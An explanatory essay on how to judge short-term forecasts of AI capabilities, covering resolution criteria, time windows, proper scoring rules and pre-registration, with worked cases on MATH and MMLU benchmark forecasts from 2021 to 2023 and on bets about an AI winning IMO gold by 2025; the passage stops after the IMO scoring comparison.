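# Judging short-term forecasts of AI capabilities: time windows, scoring rules and pre-registration

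## What it takes for a short-term forecast to be wrong

A short-term forecast of AI capabilities predicts what AI systems will be able to do within the next few months or years. Researchers publish these forecasts in papers and essays, AI companies include them in announcements of what they intend to build, and amateurs enter them on forecasting platforms, which are websites that pose set questions and record predictions. Most of these forecasts concern a milestone, which is a stated capability or benchmark result that an AI system either has or has not reached. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a marking scheme. "An AI system will solve 90% of the problems in this test" names a milestone, but "AI will get much better at mathematics" is too vague to name one.

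Short-term forecasts are appealing because people can check them in time to change their minds. They can check a forecast about next December far sooner than one about 2060, which will stay untested for decades. But many forecasts reach their date and settle very little, either because the forecaster never said what would count as a miss or because they picked a period over which their opponents expected much the same thing.

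### Flat claims and probabilities

A single outcome can refute a flat claim such as "an AI system will do X by December". If December ends and no system has done X, the claim is false.

Forecasters are hardly ever certain, and a forecast stated without a probability hides how confident they were. Someone who was 95% confident and someone who was 55% confident can write the same sentence, but a miss should count much more against the one who was more confident.

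Suppose a forecaster writes "70% chance that an AI system does X by December". Neither outcome contradicts this, because the forecaster also gave a 30% chance that X wouldn't happen by then. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, because only those rule an outcome out. Any other probability can only become more or less credible. We can judge its credibility by checking how the same person's probabilities fare over many questions, or by comparing it with someone else's forecast on the same question.

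A forecast that expresses a probability should state it as a number, because people interpret words differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop exercise by Good Judgment, a forecasting company, in which participants gave the probability they took "fair chance" to mean. Their answers ran from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. A forecaster who gave an event a "fair chance" can therefore claim some credit if it happens and deny being wrong if it doesn't, and nobody can show that they meant something else.

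### Windows and resolution criteria

Even an unhedged forecast needs a window before an outcome can refute it. The window is the period, with an opening and a closing date, within which the outcome must occur or be measurable. "Soon" has no closing date, so a forecast that uses it can never be proved wrong. "By 2025" has one, but readers will disagree about whether it means the start or the end of 2025, a big difference for a forecast that looked only two years ahead. The forecast must also specify which event has to fall inside the window, since a company may train a system in October, announce it in December and let outsiders test it in February.

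A question about whether something will happen within a window can resolve "yes" on any day, but it can resolve "no" only when the window closes. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, one of the larger forecasting platforms, uses the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time the question is open. If the average stopped on the day of a landing, forecasters could inflate their scores by entering nearly 100% at the beginning, when the only possible early answer is "yes", and lowering the figure as 2030 approached. Metaculus therefore includes the days between a landing and the scheduled close in the average, with a score of zero for each. Tallying a batch of forecasts before their windows close is misleading for the same reason, since some of the hits are already in and none of the misses are. When a window does close on a "no",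 the observer learns only that the event had not happened by then, which statisticians call right-censoring.

A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules and sources that somebody will later use to decide the outcome. That decision is called the resolution. Operationalisation means turning a loose claim into one that named evidence can settle. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and suggests a clearer one about the score the US will receive in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. A country might collapse in ways that this score captures badly, but two people who disagree about the future of the United States could at least agree, in 2050, on what the score was.

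Problems with looser wording tend to appear late, when a bet has to be settled. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made from a cultured animal product for less than $100. In late 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms did not define "regularly sell" or "restaurant". The dispute went to an arbiter, who had to define the terms more precisely after most of the relevant events had already happened.

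Making a question precise can create a new problem, because the written criteria may not match the event people care about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* also describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The essay argues that a proxy is fine to the extent that it tracks the real event, which seems right. A reader therefore has to judge the proxy separately from the forecast, since a forecaster can be right about the event and wrong under the criteria, or the reverse.

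Questions about AI are especially prone to this. *Best practices for question writing* lists "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full breadth of human ability) as a term too ambiguous to resolve a question on. It also lists "trivial pathways" as a failure mode, meaning easy ways to satisfy the letter of the criteria without the achievement the author had in mind. A question's title can also mislead, because most people who discuss a forecast never read past it. Metaculus therefore asks question writers to make the title match the resolution conditions (*Question writing and submission guidelines*), and its moderators check that the title claims neither more nor less than the criteria do (*Question Approval Checklist*). If the title is "AI overtakes mathematicians" and the criteria require a certain mark on one exam, people will quote a "yes" as evidence that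 AI has overtaken mathematicians.

### Scoring a probability

Scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome is a bad rule, although it is the obvious one and looks fair. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.8 if it happens and 0.2 if it doesn't.

Metaculus uses a fair die to show that the naive rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, rewards misreporting. You know that the probability of rolling a six is one in six, about 17%. An honest answer of 17% scores 0.83 on each of the five other faces and 0.17 on the six, an average of 0.72. An answer of 5%, which you know to be false, scores 0.95 on each of the five other faces and 0.05 on the six, a higher average of 0.80.

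Let q be the probability a forecaster believes and p the probability they state. Their expected naive score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which equals (1 − q) + p(2q − 1). This is linear in p, so a forecaster who wants the highest expected score will state 0% if q is below one half and 100% if q is above one half. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists the same rule, under the name "absolute score", as an example of an improper scoring rule.

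A scoring rule is a formula for grading probabilities. It is proper if stating your true belief gives you the best expected score, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives you a worse one. Two strictly proper rules matter most for yes/no questions. Let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

- The Brier score is (p − y)². It runs from 0 for a confident forecast that came true to 1 for a confident forecast that failed.
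- The log score, written as a penalty, is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. It starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

Lower is better for both scores. For the Brier score, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't change. The first term is zero only when p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest there. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches the same result by setting the derivative to zero, and that method also works for the log score.

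Back to the die. The table gives the average over the six faces. The naive and log columns follow Metaculus's example, with a row for 0% and a column for the Brier score worked out in the same way. (Metaculus prints 0.51 as the last log figure; the exact value rounds to 0.50.)

| Stated chance of a six | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log penalty (lower is better) |
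|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.167 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | 0.54 |
| 17% (honest) | 0.72 | 0.139 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | 0.50 |

The problem seen with dice also occurs in real forecasts. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) tested several scoring rules on 16,015 records of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, with forecasts made 48 hours ahead. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five weather-model runs, and they used each rule to choose the curve's width as a multiple of the spread among the runs. The real errors were larger than that spread, so a sensible multiple had to be above 1. Under four proper rules, the best multiple was between 1.6 and 2.4. Under the continuous version of the naive rule, it was 0.05, which would mean near-certainty about pressures the runs predicted rather poorly.

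The same thing happens with forecasts of when an event will occur. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 product failures and five forecasters whose quality they had set in advance. The naive rule gave the top rank to a forecaster who had the same information as the best one but predicted failure too early and with too much confidence. Two proper rules, the log score and the CRPS (a score for numerical quantities), ranked those two forecasters correctly.

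### What a single score cannot tell

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts score best on average, but not on every question. Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance. On its scale, where higher is better, an honest forecast of 80% scores 68 points if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, while an overconfident forecast of 99% scores 99 or −564. If the 80% belief is accurate, the overconfident forecast gets the better score four times out of five. Metaculus concludes that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

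Over a run of questions, we can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often things happen. About 80% of the things a forecaster gives 80% should happen. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, pair calibration with sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are and, unlike calibration, doesn't depend on the outcomes. They say a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

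Good calibration doesn't prove skill. The Brier score is named after Brier (1950), who wanted a way to grade weather forecasters that would stop them from "hedging" and "playing the system". His paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives an example of ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill who somehow knew the overall frequency could say 30% every time and be perfectly calibrated. That would score 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which is double the one now usual for yes/no questions. The actual forecasts scored a better 0.19, because they leaned high on the wet days and low on the dry ones. The constant 30% is an example of a baseline forecast, a simple comparison such as no change or a continued trend. A score means little until one knows what a baseline would have scored on the same questions.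 Some questions are easier than others, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of forecasts mix up the skill of the forecaster with the predictability of the thing forecast.

The choice between proper rules also matters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. They also note that Metaculus chose the log score and Good Judgment Open the Brier score. Suppose that nine out of ten events happen, and that Anna gave all ten a probability of 99.9% while Ben gave all ten 70%. Anna has the better average Brier score (0.100 against 0.130), but Ben has the better average log penalty (0.44 against 0.69).

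The reversal comes entirely from the one event that didn't happen. The Brier score's penalty for a single miss is at most 1, but Anna's penalty under the log score is 6.9, and it would have been infinite if she had said 100%. Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which prevents infinite penalties but not large ones. The log score therefore comes closest to treating a probability like a flat claim, because a forecaster who says something is certain and is wrong can never recover. Whether that is too harsh depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone planning around a dangerous capability may care a great deal if a forecaster wrongly called it impossible.

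### Fixing it in advance

If Anna and Ben can choose the scoring rule after the tenth event, each will choose the one that makes them win. The same goes for the time window, the criteria, the baseline and the set of forecasts that count. Pre-registration means publishing or time-stamping the forecast, its criteria and the planned analysis before anyone knows the outcome.

Metaculus scores users on exact, time-stamped predictions, so nobody can quietly revise an earlier forecast. A dated blog post offers weaker protection, provided the author doesn't edit it. Neither necessarily fixes how someone will later analyse a batch of forecasts, which leaves room for discretion. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* mentions a publicly pre-registered study of old long-range forecasts, which the organisation had commissioned. The study drew its forecasts from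 a slightly different set of documents than the plan listed. This may well have been harmless, but the public plan lets readers see that the set changed and ask why, instead of assuming that the final set was the natural choice.

Pre-registration cannot make a vague forecast testable. A time stamp on "a fair chance, fairly soon" records when the forecast was made, but not what result would count against it. Open Philanthropy's essay lists imprecise wording first among its difficulties with judging old predictions.

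### Two forecasters and a one-year window

If a forecast has a clear milestone, a firm time window and a number on record, how much can we learn from the outcome about who was right?

Two forecasters can be compared with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one made the observed outcome than the other did. If one gave an event 60% and the other gave it 20%, and it happened, the outcome favours the 60% forecaster by 3 to 1. If it did not happen, the outcome favours the 20% forecaster by 80 to 40, or 2 to 1. A reader can update their prior odds on which forecaster understands the matter better by multiplying those odds by the ratio. Gneiting and Raftery show that, when both forecasts were fully specified before the data came in, the difference between their log scores is the logarithm of this ratio, which the statistician I. J. Good called the weight of evidence in 1952.

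Suppose two people disagree about when AI will reach some milestone. Each assumes that, as long as it hasn't been reached, the chance of reaching it in the next year stays the same. One person's median forecast is 3 years away, meaning they give even odds that the milestone will be reached within 3 years. The other's median is 10 years away. If the milestone matters, the two would make quite different plans.

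If the milestone has a constant yearly chance of arriving and the median is m years, the probability that it has not arrived after t years is 2 to the power −t/m. After one year, that probability is 0.794 for the faster forecaster, who therefore gives arrival within a year a 20.6% chance, and 0.933 for the slower forecaster, who gives it 6.7%.

If the year ends without the event, the result favours the slower forecaster, who gave that outcome a probability of 0.933, compared with the faster forecaster's 0.794, a ratio of 1.18 to 1. A reader who began at even odds between the two should now give the slower view 54%. The shift is small because both forecasters expected a "no". A "yes" would have favoured the faster view by 20.6% to 6.7%, about 3.1 to 1, and moved the same reader to about 75% for that view.

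Longer windows help, slowly.

| Window | Faster view: chance of "yes" | Slower view: chance of "yes" | A "yes" favours the faster view by | A "no" favours the slower view by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20.6% | 6.7% | 3.1 to 1 | 1.18 to 1 |
| 3 years | 50% | 18.8% | 2.7 to 1 | 1.62 to 1 |
| 10 years | 90.1% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

The three-year row shows that three years of "no" favour the slower view by only 1.62 to 1 (the one-year ratio cubed). People start to say at this point that the faster forecaster was wrong, because their median date has passed without the event, but they gave exactly 50% to that outcome. On these assumptions, it would take a little over 14 years without the event to reach 10 to 1.

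Much of this depends on assuming a constant yearly chance, which is convenient but often a poor description of what forecasters believe. Another forecaster whose median is also 3 years might expect steady progress, think the first year is too early, and give it a 2% chance. If the milestone isn't reached that year, the result favours this forecaster over the slower one by 0.98 to 0.933, or 1.05 to 1, even though this forecaster expects the milestone far sooner. So whether a year without the milestone counts against fast timelines depends on the probability each forecaster gave for that particular year.

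A short-term forecast can be resolved soon and still barely separate the views it was meant to test. It separates them well when they give very different probabilities for that short window. If one view gives a 90% chance of a result by next December and another gives 10%, either outcome favours one of them by 9 to 1, so a single year separates them more than a decade did in the table.

Such questions are hard to find, because people who disagree about the next twenty years often agree about the next one. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, looked for them in the debate about risks from AI. The team interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 highly skilled generalist forecasters, and produced 75 questions whose answers would cause the participants to significantly update their views. They then measured how much information each question would give about a far-off outcome,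 human extinction caused by AI. In this approach, forecasters consider in advance what a "no" would change. For example, a forecaster might say beforehand that a miss next December would move them from a 3-year median to a 6-year one. If they only say afterwards that the miss changes nothing, it is hard to tell whether that was always their view.

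## Forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, 2021 to 2023

A benchmark score suits a short-term forecast well, because it is a published number and a forecaster can spread probability over every value it might take. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of this kind on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants had to forecast the state of the art, meaning the best score any AI system had reached, on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. There were four benchmarks:

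- MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, which the system must answer without a list of options.
- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level.
- Something Something v2, a test of recognising what happens in short videos.
- CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, which measures how well a system classifies images after someone has altered them to mislead it.

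Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, a post from July 2022, quotes the rules for MATH from a parallel Metaculus question meant to resolve identically. A score counted if it had appeared by 30 June in a published paper or an AI company's official announcement. The system did not have to be publicly available. It could write out its working, and its developers could train it on anything except the test questions. Steinhardt would decide ambiguous cases. Every question resolved on its set date and not before, so a batch of early successes could not make the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

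The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over the four years. Hypermind typically pays forecasters according to a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest answers. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per yearly question. He later wondered whether this was enough to make people try hard. Because the pool was fixed, helping a rival reduced a forecaster's own winnings, and hardly anyone explained their reasoning on the question pages.

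### The first resolution

The best system in August 2021 solved 6.9% of MATH. Hypermind's forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, who didn't register a numerical forecast of his own, wrote at the time that the 2025 figure surprised him because he had expected the problems to stay hard for longer.

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
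|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals, the ranges that the crowd thought had a 90% chance of containing the results. If the intervals had been accurate and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The questions weren't independent, since better language models raise both MATH and MMLU scores, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

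The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model that Google built from PaLM, an existing model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google trained PaLM further on technical papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote out its steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It also attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer, which alone added almost 17 points.

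Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the very day the forecasts resolved. The record before then was about 7%. If the question had closed on 29 June, the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high, and people might have cited it as an example of hype. (Steinhardt's second evaluation, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), dates Minerva to July 2022, which would put it outside the window, but he counted it when he resolved the question.)

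The contest asked for forecasts for several years. The MATH score of 50.3% was already far above the 21% that the crowd had forecast for June 2023 and the 31% for June 2024, and just short of the 52% for June 2025. A one-day delay would therefore have moved the miss to the following year's question without making the crowd's view of progress any more accurate. The MMLU miss did not depend on a day's difference either, since DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached 67.5% in March.

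### Putting a number on the miss

We can check whether a result fell inside a credible interval, but to measure how badly the forecast did, we need a scoring rule that works for a numerical quantity.

Suppose a forecaster describes their beliefs with a curve f, called a probability density, where the area under the curve between any two scores is the probability that the result lies between them. Let F(z) be the probability that the result is z or lower, and let x be the actual result. The two usual proper rules, both written so that lower is better, are:

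- The log penalty, −ln f(x), which depends only on the height of the curve at the actual result.
- The CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), ∫ (F(z) − 1[x ≤ z])² dz, where 1[x ≤ z] is 1 if the result was z or lower and 0 otherwise.

For any threshold z, a forecast implies a probability that the result will be z or lower, and we can give that probability a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. It is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, here percentage points. If a forecaster puts all their probability on a single number, the CRPS equals the distance between that number and the result.

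Two invented forecasts for MATH in June 2022 show how much the rule matters. Both are normal distributions centred on 12.7, one with a standard deviation of 5 points and the other with a standard deviation of 20. Neither standard deviation comes from the Hypermind crowd's forecast. The last two columns show what would have happened if Minerva had come out a day later and the record had still been 6.9%.

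| Invented forecast | Log penalty, result 50.3 | CRPS, result 50.3 | Log penalty, result 6.9 | CRPS, result 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 12.7, spread 5 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Centre 12.7, spread 20 | 5.7 | 26.8 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

With the actual result, the narrow forecast's log penalty is 25.1 higher than the wide forecast's, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 80 billion to 1 in favour of the wide forecast. Under the CRPS, the wide forecast is better by less than a quarter. Both forecasts were centred 37.6 points from the result. The CRPS depends mostly on that distance, whereas the log penalty depends mostly on how unlikely the forecaster had considered the result. The size of the error therefore depends on the scoring rule. If the result had been 6.9%, the narrow forecast would have scored better under both rules.

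Forecasting platforms soften the log penalty so that a surprising result can't produce an extreme score. Metaculus, for example, adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every density. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* used CRPS to score forecasts on the platform's numerical AI questions, on a scale roughly comparable to Brier scores. The community's forecasts scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a baseline.

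The wide forecast in the example is clearly flawed because it gives about a 26% chance to a score below zero. A sensible forecaster in 2021 would have wanted a lopsided curve, with little probability below the existing record and a long tail above it, but Hypermind's forecasters had trouble entering one.

### How much of the miss belonged to the tool

Hypermind's interface restricted the shape of the distributions forecasters could enter, and on some questions it capped the standard deviation. These limits made some forecasts narrower than the forecasters' actual beliefs and may account for part of the error.

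Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had complained about the limit on forecast width before the results came in, writing in his notes on the MMLU question, "Why is the max SD so low???" Afterwards he estimated how much a better interface would have helped. On MATH he hadn't used the maximum width available. He thought a more flexible tool would probably have led him to put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% confident that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile (the score he thought only 5% likely to be exceeded). On MMLU he gave a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's.

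Another forecast supports him on MATH. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the group used a tool that didn't limit the shape or width of its distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. The group didn't forecast 2022, but it would presumably have put that score much further out in the tail for that year.

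So the interface explains little of the forecast error on MATH and possibly a good part of the error on MMLU. It also affects which scoring rule is fair. A log penalty on a capped distribution partly reflects the cap, and the invented forecasts show how large that effect can be. The cap distorts a comparison of medians, or the CRPS, much less.

Contest rankings were little help in judging how far off the forecasts were. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland reports that he came 70th out of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions, as did the rest of the crowd.

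### The second round

When the first results came in, Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. He couldn't show it, because no researchers had registered forecasts in advance. His 2021 remarks showed that he had expected slower progress than the crowd did, but not how much slower.

On 17 July 2022 he published his own distributions for June 2023, along with the reasoning behind them, in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. They came from a one-hour exercise with his research group, who approached the MATH question from several directions:

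- The record had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% at about 2.9 points a month, which would lead to 85.1% if it continued. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump, and at 60% of the old pace the score would be 71%.
- The group listed possible improvements to Minerva and guessed that a large company that seriously tried would gain a median of 21 points, which also gives about 71%.
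- From the rate at which companies had published major language models and mathematics papers, he estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress at all.

This led him to a median of 71%, which he raised to 73% after seeing the Metaculus community's median of 74%. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. For MMLU his median was 82%, with a 25% chance of a score above 89%.

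The results were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. The 41st percentile means that he had given a 41% chance to a MATH score of 69.6% or lower.

Results near the middle percentiles of a forecast are a good sign, but a vague forecast can produce them too. Someone who knew nothing about AI and spread their probability evenly from 0% to 100% on both questions would have seen the results fall at about the 70th and 86th percentiles, inside a 90% interval. The log penalty helps distinguish skill from vagueness. If we spread Steinhardt's probability evenly between the percentiles he listed, his penalties were roughly 3.7 and 3.3, against 4.6 on each question for the uniform forecast. Together, the two results were about nine times as likely under his forecasts as under the uniform ones, which is decent evidence of skill for two questions but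 not overwhelming.

We can also compare his medians with some simpler forecasts, using numbers that he published in the same post.

| Forecast made by mid-July 2022 | MATH | Error | MMLU | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 19.3 | 67.5% | 18.9 |
| Past pace continues | 85.1% | 15.5 | 89% | 2.6 |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 5.5 | 72.5% | 13.9 |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 3.4 | 82% | 4.4 |

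Steinhardt's judgement that progress would slow made his MATH forecast much more accurate, but on MMLU he would have done better to extend the trend. Extending it from 74.2%, the score he calculated for a system combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, gives 89%. The Hypermind crowd again underestimated progress on both benchmarks. Its forecasts stayed open until 14 August, so its members could have read his argument that their MMLU figure was too low, but the MMLU result was still far outside their final distribution.

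In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. He compared forecasts from the same day in July 2022. Comparisons between a crowd and an individual need a common date because the crowd's forecast can keep changing. The last community forecast shown on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* had a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%. The community had therefore moved away from the eventual 69.6% after July, and the result fell just outside the middle half of its distribution. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the middle half of the last forecast was a narrow range around the result, from 85.6% to 87.9%. This accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI had published the winning score, GPT-4's, in March 2023, months before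 the closing date.

Steinhardt also came to think better of his colleagues' forecasting, because experts who wrote down formal predictions, including those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, did better than he had expected. He noted that his earlier low opinion came from "informal hallway conversations". As he says, selection may explain some of the improvement, since researchers who volunteer numbers are perhaps the most likely to be right.

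### Right for the right reasons?

The result of 69.6% was close to the median forecast of 73%. Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the improvement to come from, so he could check whether the forecast was close only by luck.

The 69.6% score came from Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which adapted GPT-4 to mathematics problems. Steinhardt put the gain over Minerva at 18 points (the published scores differ by 19.3) and guessed how much of it came from each source. The table compares those guesses with the forecasts he had registered a year earlier.

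| Source of improvement | Registered in July 2022 | Estimated contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than majority vote to choose among many answers | 8 points easy to imagine, up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought methods | 3 to 5 easy to imagine, up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
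| A larger model | a couple, if anyone built one | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

His list included most of the right causes, and several had roughly the effect he expected. But the biggest item on it contributed nothing to the official score. The same paper had a better way of choosing among answers, which added about 10 points, but it was trained on data that the rules didn't allow. He had also forgotten that newer models train on more data as well as being larger, and that a new system could be worse than an earlier one in some respect, as this one was in training on less mathematics than Minerva. He called the reasoning "good but not great". That seems fair, and it is less flattering than a judgment based on the 41st percentile alone would be.

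His reasoning about MMLU was somewhat more accurate. He had expected the gains to come mainly from general improvements to language models, and GPT-4 set the record without special training for the test. He had also expected better chain-of-thought prompting to help, but GPT-4's record result didn't use it.

This kind of check has limits. The right-hand column consists of guesses, because OpenAI had not published enough about GPT-4 to establish what each change contributed. For instance, the 8 points for chain-of-thought methods are based on an analogy with another paper, in which a similar technique raised the score on an easier test from 74% to 82%. Steinhardt also wrote the reasons, estimated the causes and graded how well they matched himself. Still, because the reasons are public and dated, someone else can regrade them. If he had published only the bottom-line number, nobody could have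 found the mistakes about data, and he could easily have repeated them.

### The calculator dispute

The exclusion of the extra 10 points is an example of criteria working as intended. If those points had counted, the MATH score would have been close to 80%, at about the 68th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st. The rules already limited what a system could train on, so excluding the points didn't require a new rule, but the rules did not mention calculators.

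Soon after the 2023 closing date, a reader commented under *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run its own programs. Another commenter, who had apparently helped collect the human scores for the dataset, replied that such results wouldn't count. The contests that supplied the problems forbid calculators, and so did the tests of human performance. A program can also solve some of the problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which removes most of the reasoning the benchmark is supposed to measure.

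A third participant in the discussion found nothing in the Metaculus question that ruled out calculators. Someone replied that the restriction had been specified in early 2022, in a comment on a different Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). Others doubted that the restriction made sense, because a language model could in principle contain a calculator in its own circuitry. The reply was that people also do sums in their heads, and exam rules still distinguish mental arithmetic from using a pocket calculator.

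Both sides have a reasonable view of what the test should measure, but the rules seem to give little support for the restriction. They allowed "scratch space" and didn't mention tools. Steinhardt, whom the rules named as the judge of ambiguous cases, evidently thought in July 2022 that a calculator would count. He listed one among the likely improvements and gave it about a 50% chance of being tried if an industry lab published a paper focused on mathematics. A forecaster who had read the comment under Barnett's question would have been predicting a different quantity.

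The 84.3% result came too late to affect the 2023 resolution, but it was 14.7 points above the official 69.6%, a gap more than four times the error in Steinhardt's median. A year later, the same ambiguity about external tools could have decided whether a forecast looked good or terrible. A sentence in the criteria stating whether such tools were allowed would have prevented this.

Both benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. Barnett's question about the best MATH score by the start of 2025 resolved at 94.8%, and leading models have also passed 90% on MMLU. Metaculus scheduled the final resolution of its multi-year question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) for 29 August 2025, and the question's page lists it as closed to predictions and waiting to be resolved.

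## A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours each day. A perfect score is 42 points, and the score needed for a gold medal varies from year to year. The problems are new each time, so an AI system finished before the contest can't have been trained on them.

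In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Several people had put a probability on this years earlier. A gold medal is a yes/no outcome, unlike a MATH score, so the Brier and log scores for yes/no questions apply directly.

### The odds on record

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both work on the dangers of advanced AI, but they disagree about whether its abilities will grow gradually or in sudden leaps. In November 2021 they looked for a question that would expose the disagreement and resolve soon. Christiano's February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records the question they chose. Christiano gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and added, "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold'". Yudkowsky had said, "My probability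 is at least 16%". Christiano invited him to name a higher number, which would earn Yudkowsky more credit if an AI won. Christiano then emailed him, and afterwards treated the figure as exactly 16%.

Two more forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity or "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed groups. One question asked for the year in which an AI would win IMO gold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the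 actual outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts gave it 8.6%.

The table treats all four as forecasts of a yes/no question, gold by 2025. Lower is better throughout.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score | Log penalty | Brier score if no AI had won | Log penalty if no AI had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
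| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 2.53 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 1.83 | 0.026 | 0.17 |

Someone with no knowledge of the subject who guessed 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69, better than all four forecasts. This is a common problem with scoring a single question.

Which pair of forecasts was further apart depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the gap between Christiano and Yudkowsky (0.141) is larger than the gap between the tournament groups (0.119). Under the log score, the tournament gap is almost twice as large as the other (1.32 against 0.69). When an event happens after being given small probabilities, the gap in Brier scores depends mostly on the difference in percentage points, while the gap in log scores depends on the ratio. The tournament groups' probabilities, 2.3% and 8.6%, differ by 6.3 percentage points and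 a factor of about 3.7. Christiano's and Yudkowsky's, 8% and 16%, differ by 8 percentage points and a factor of 2.

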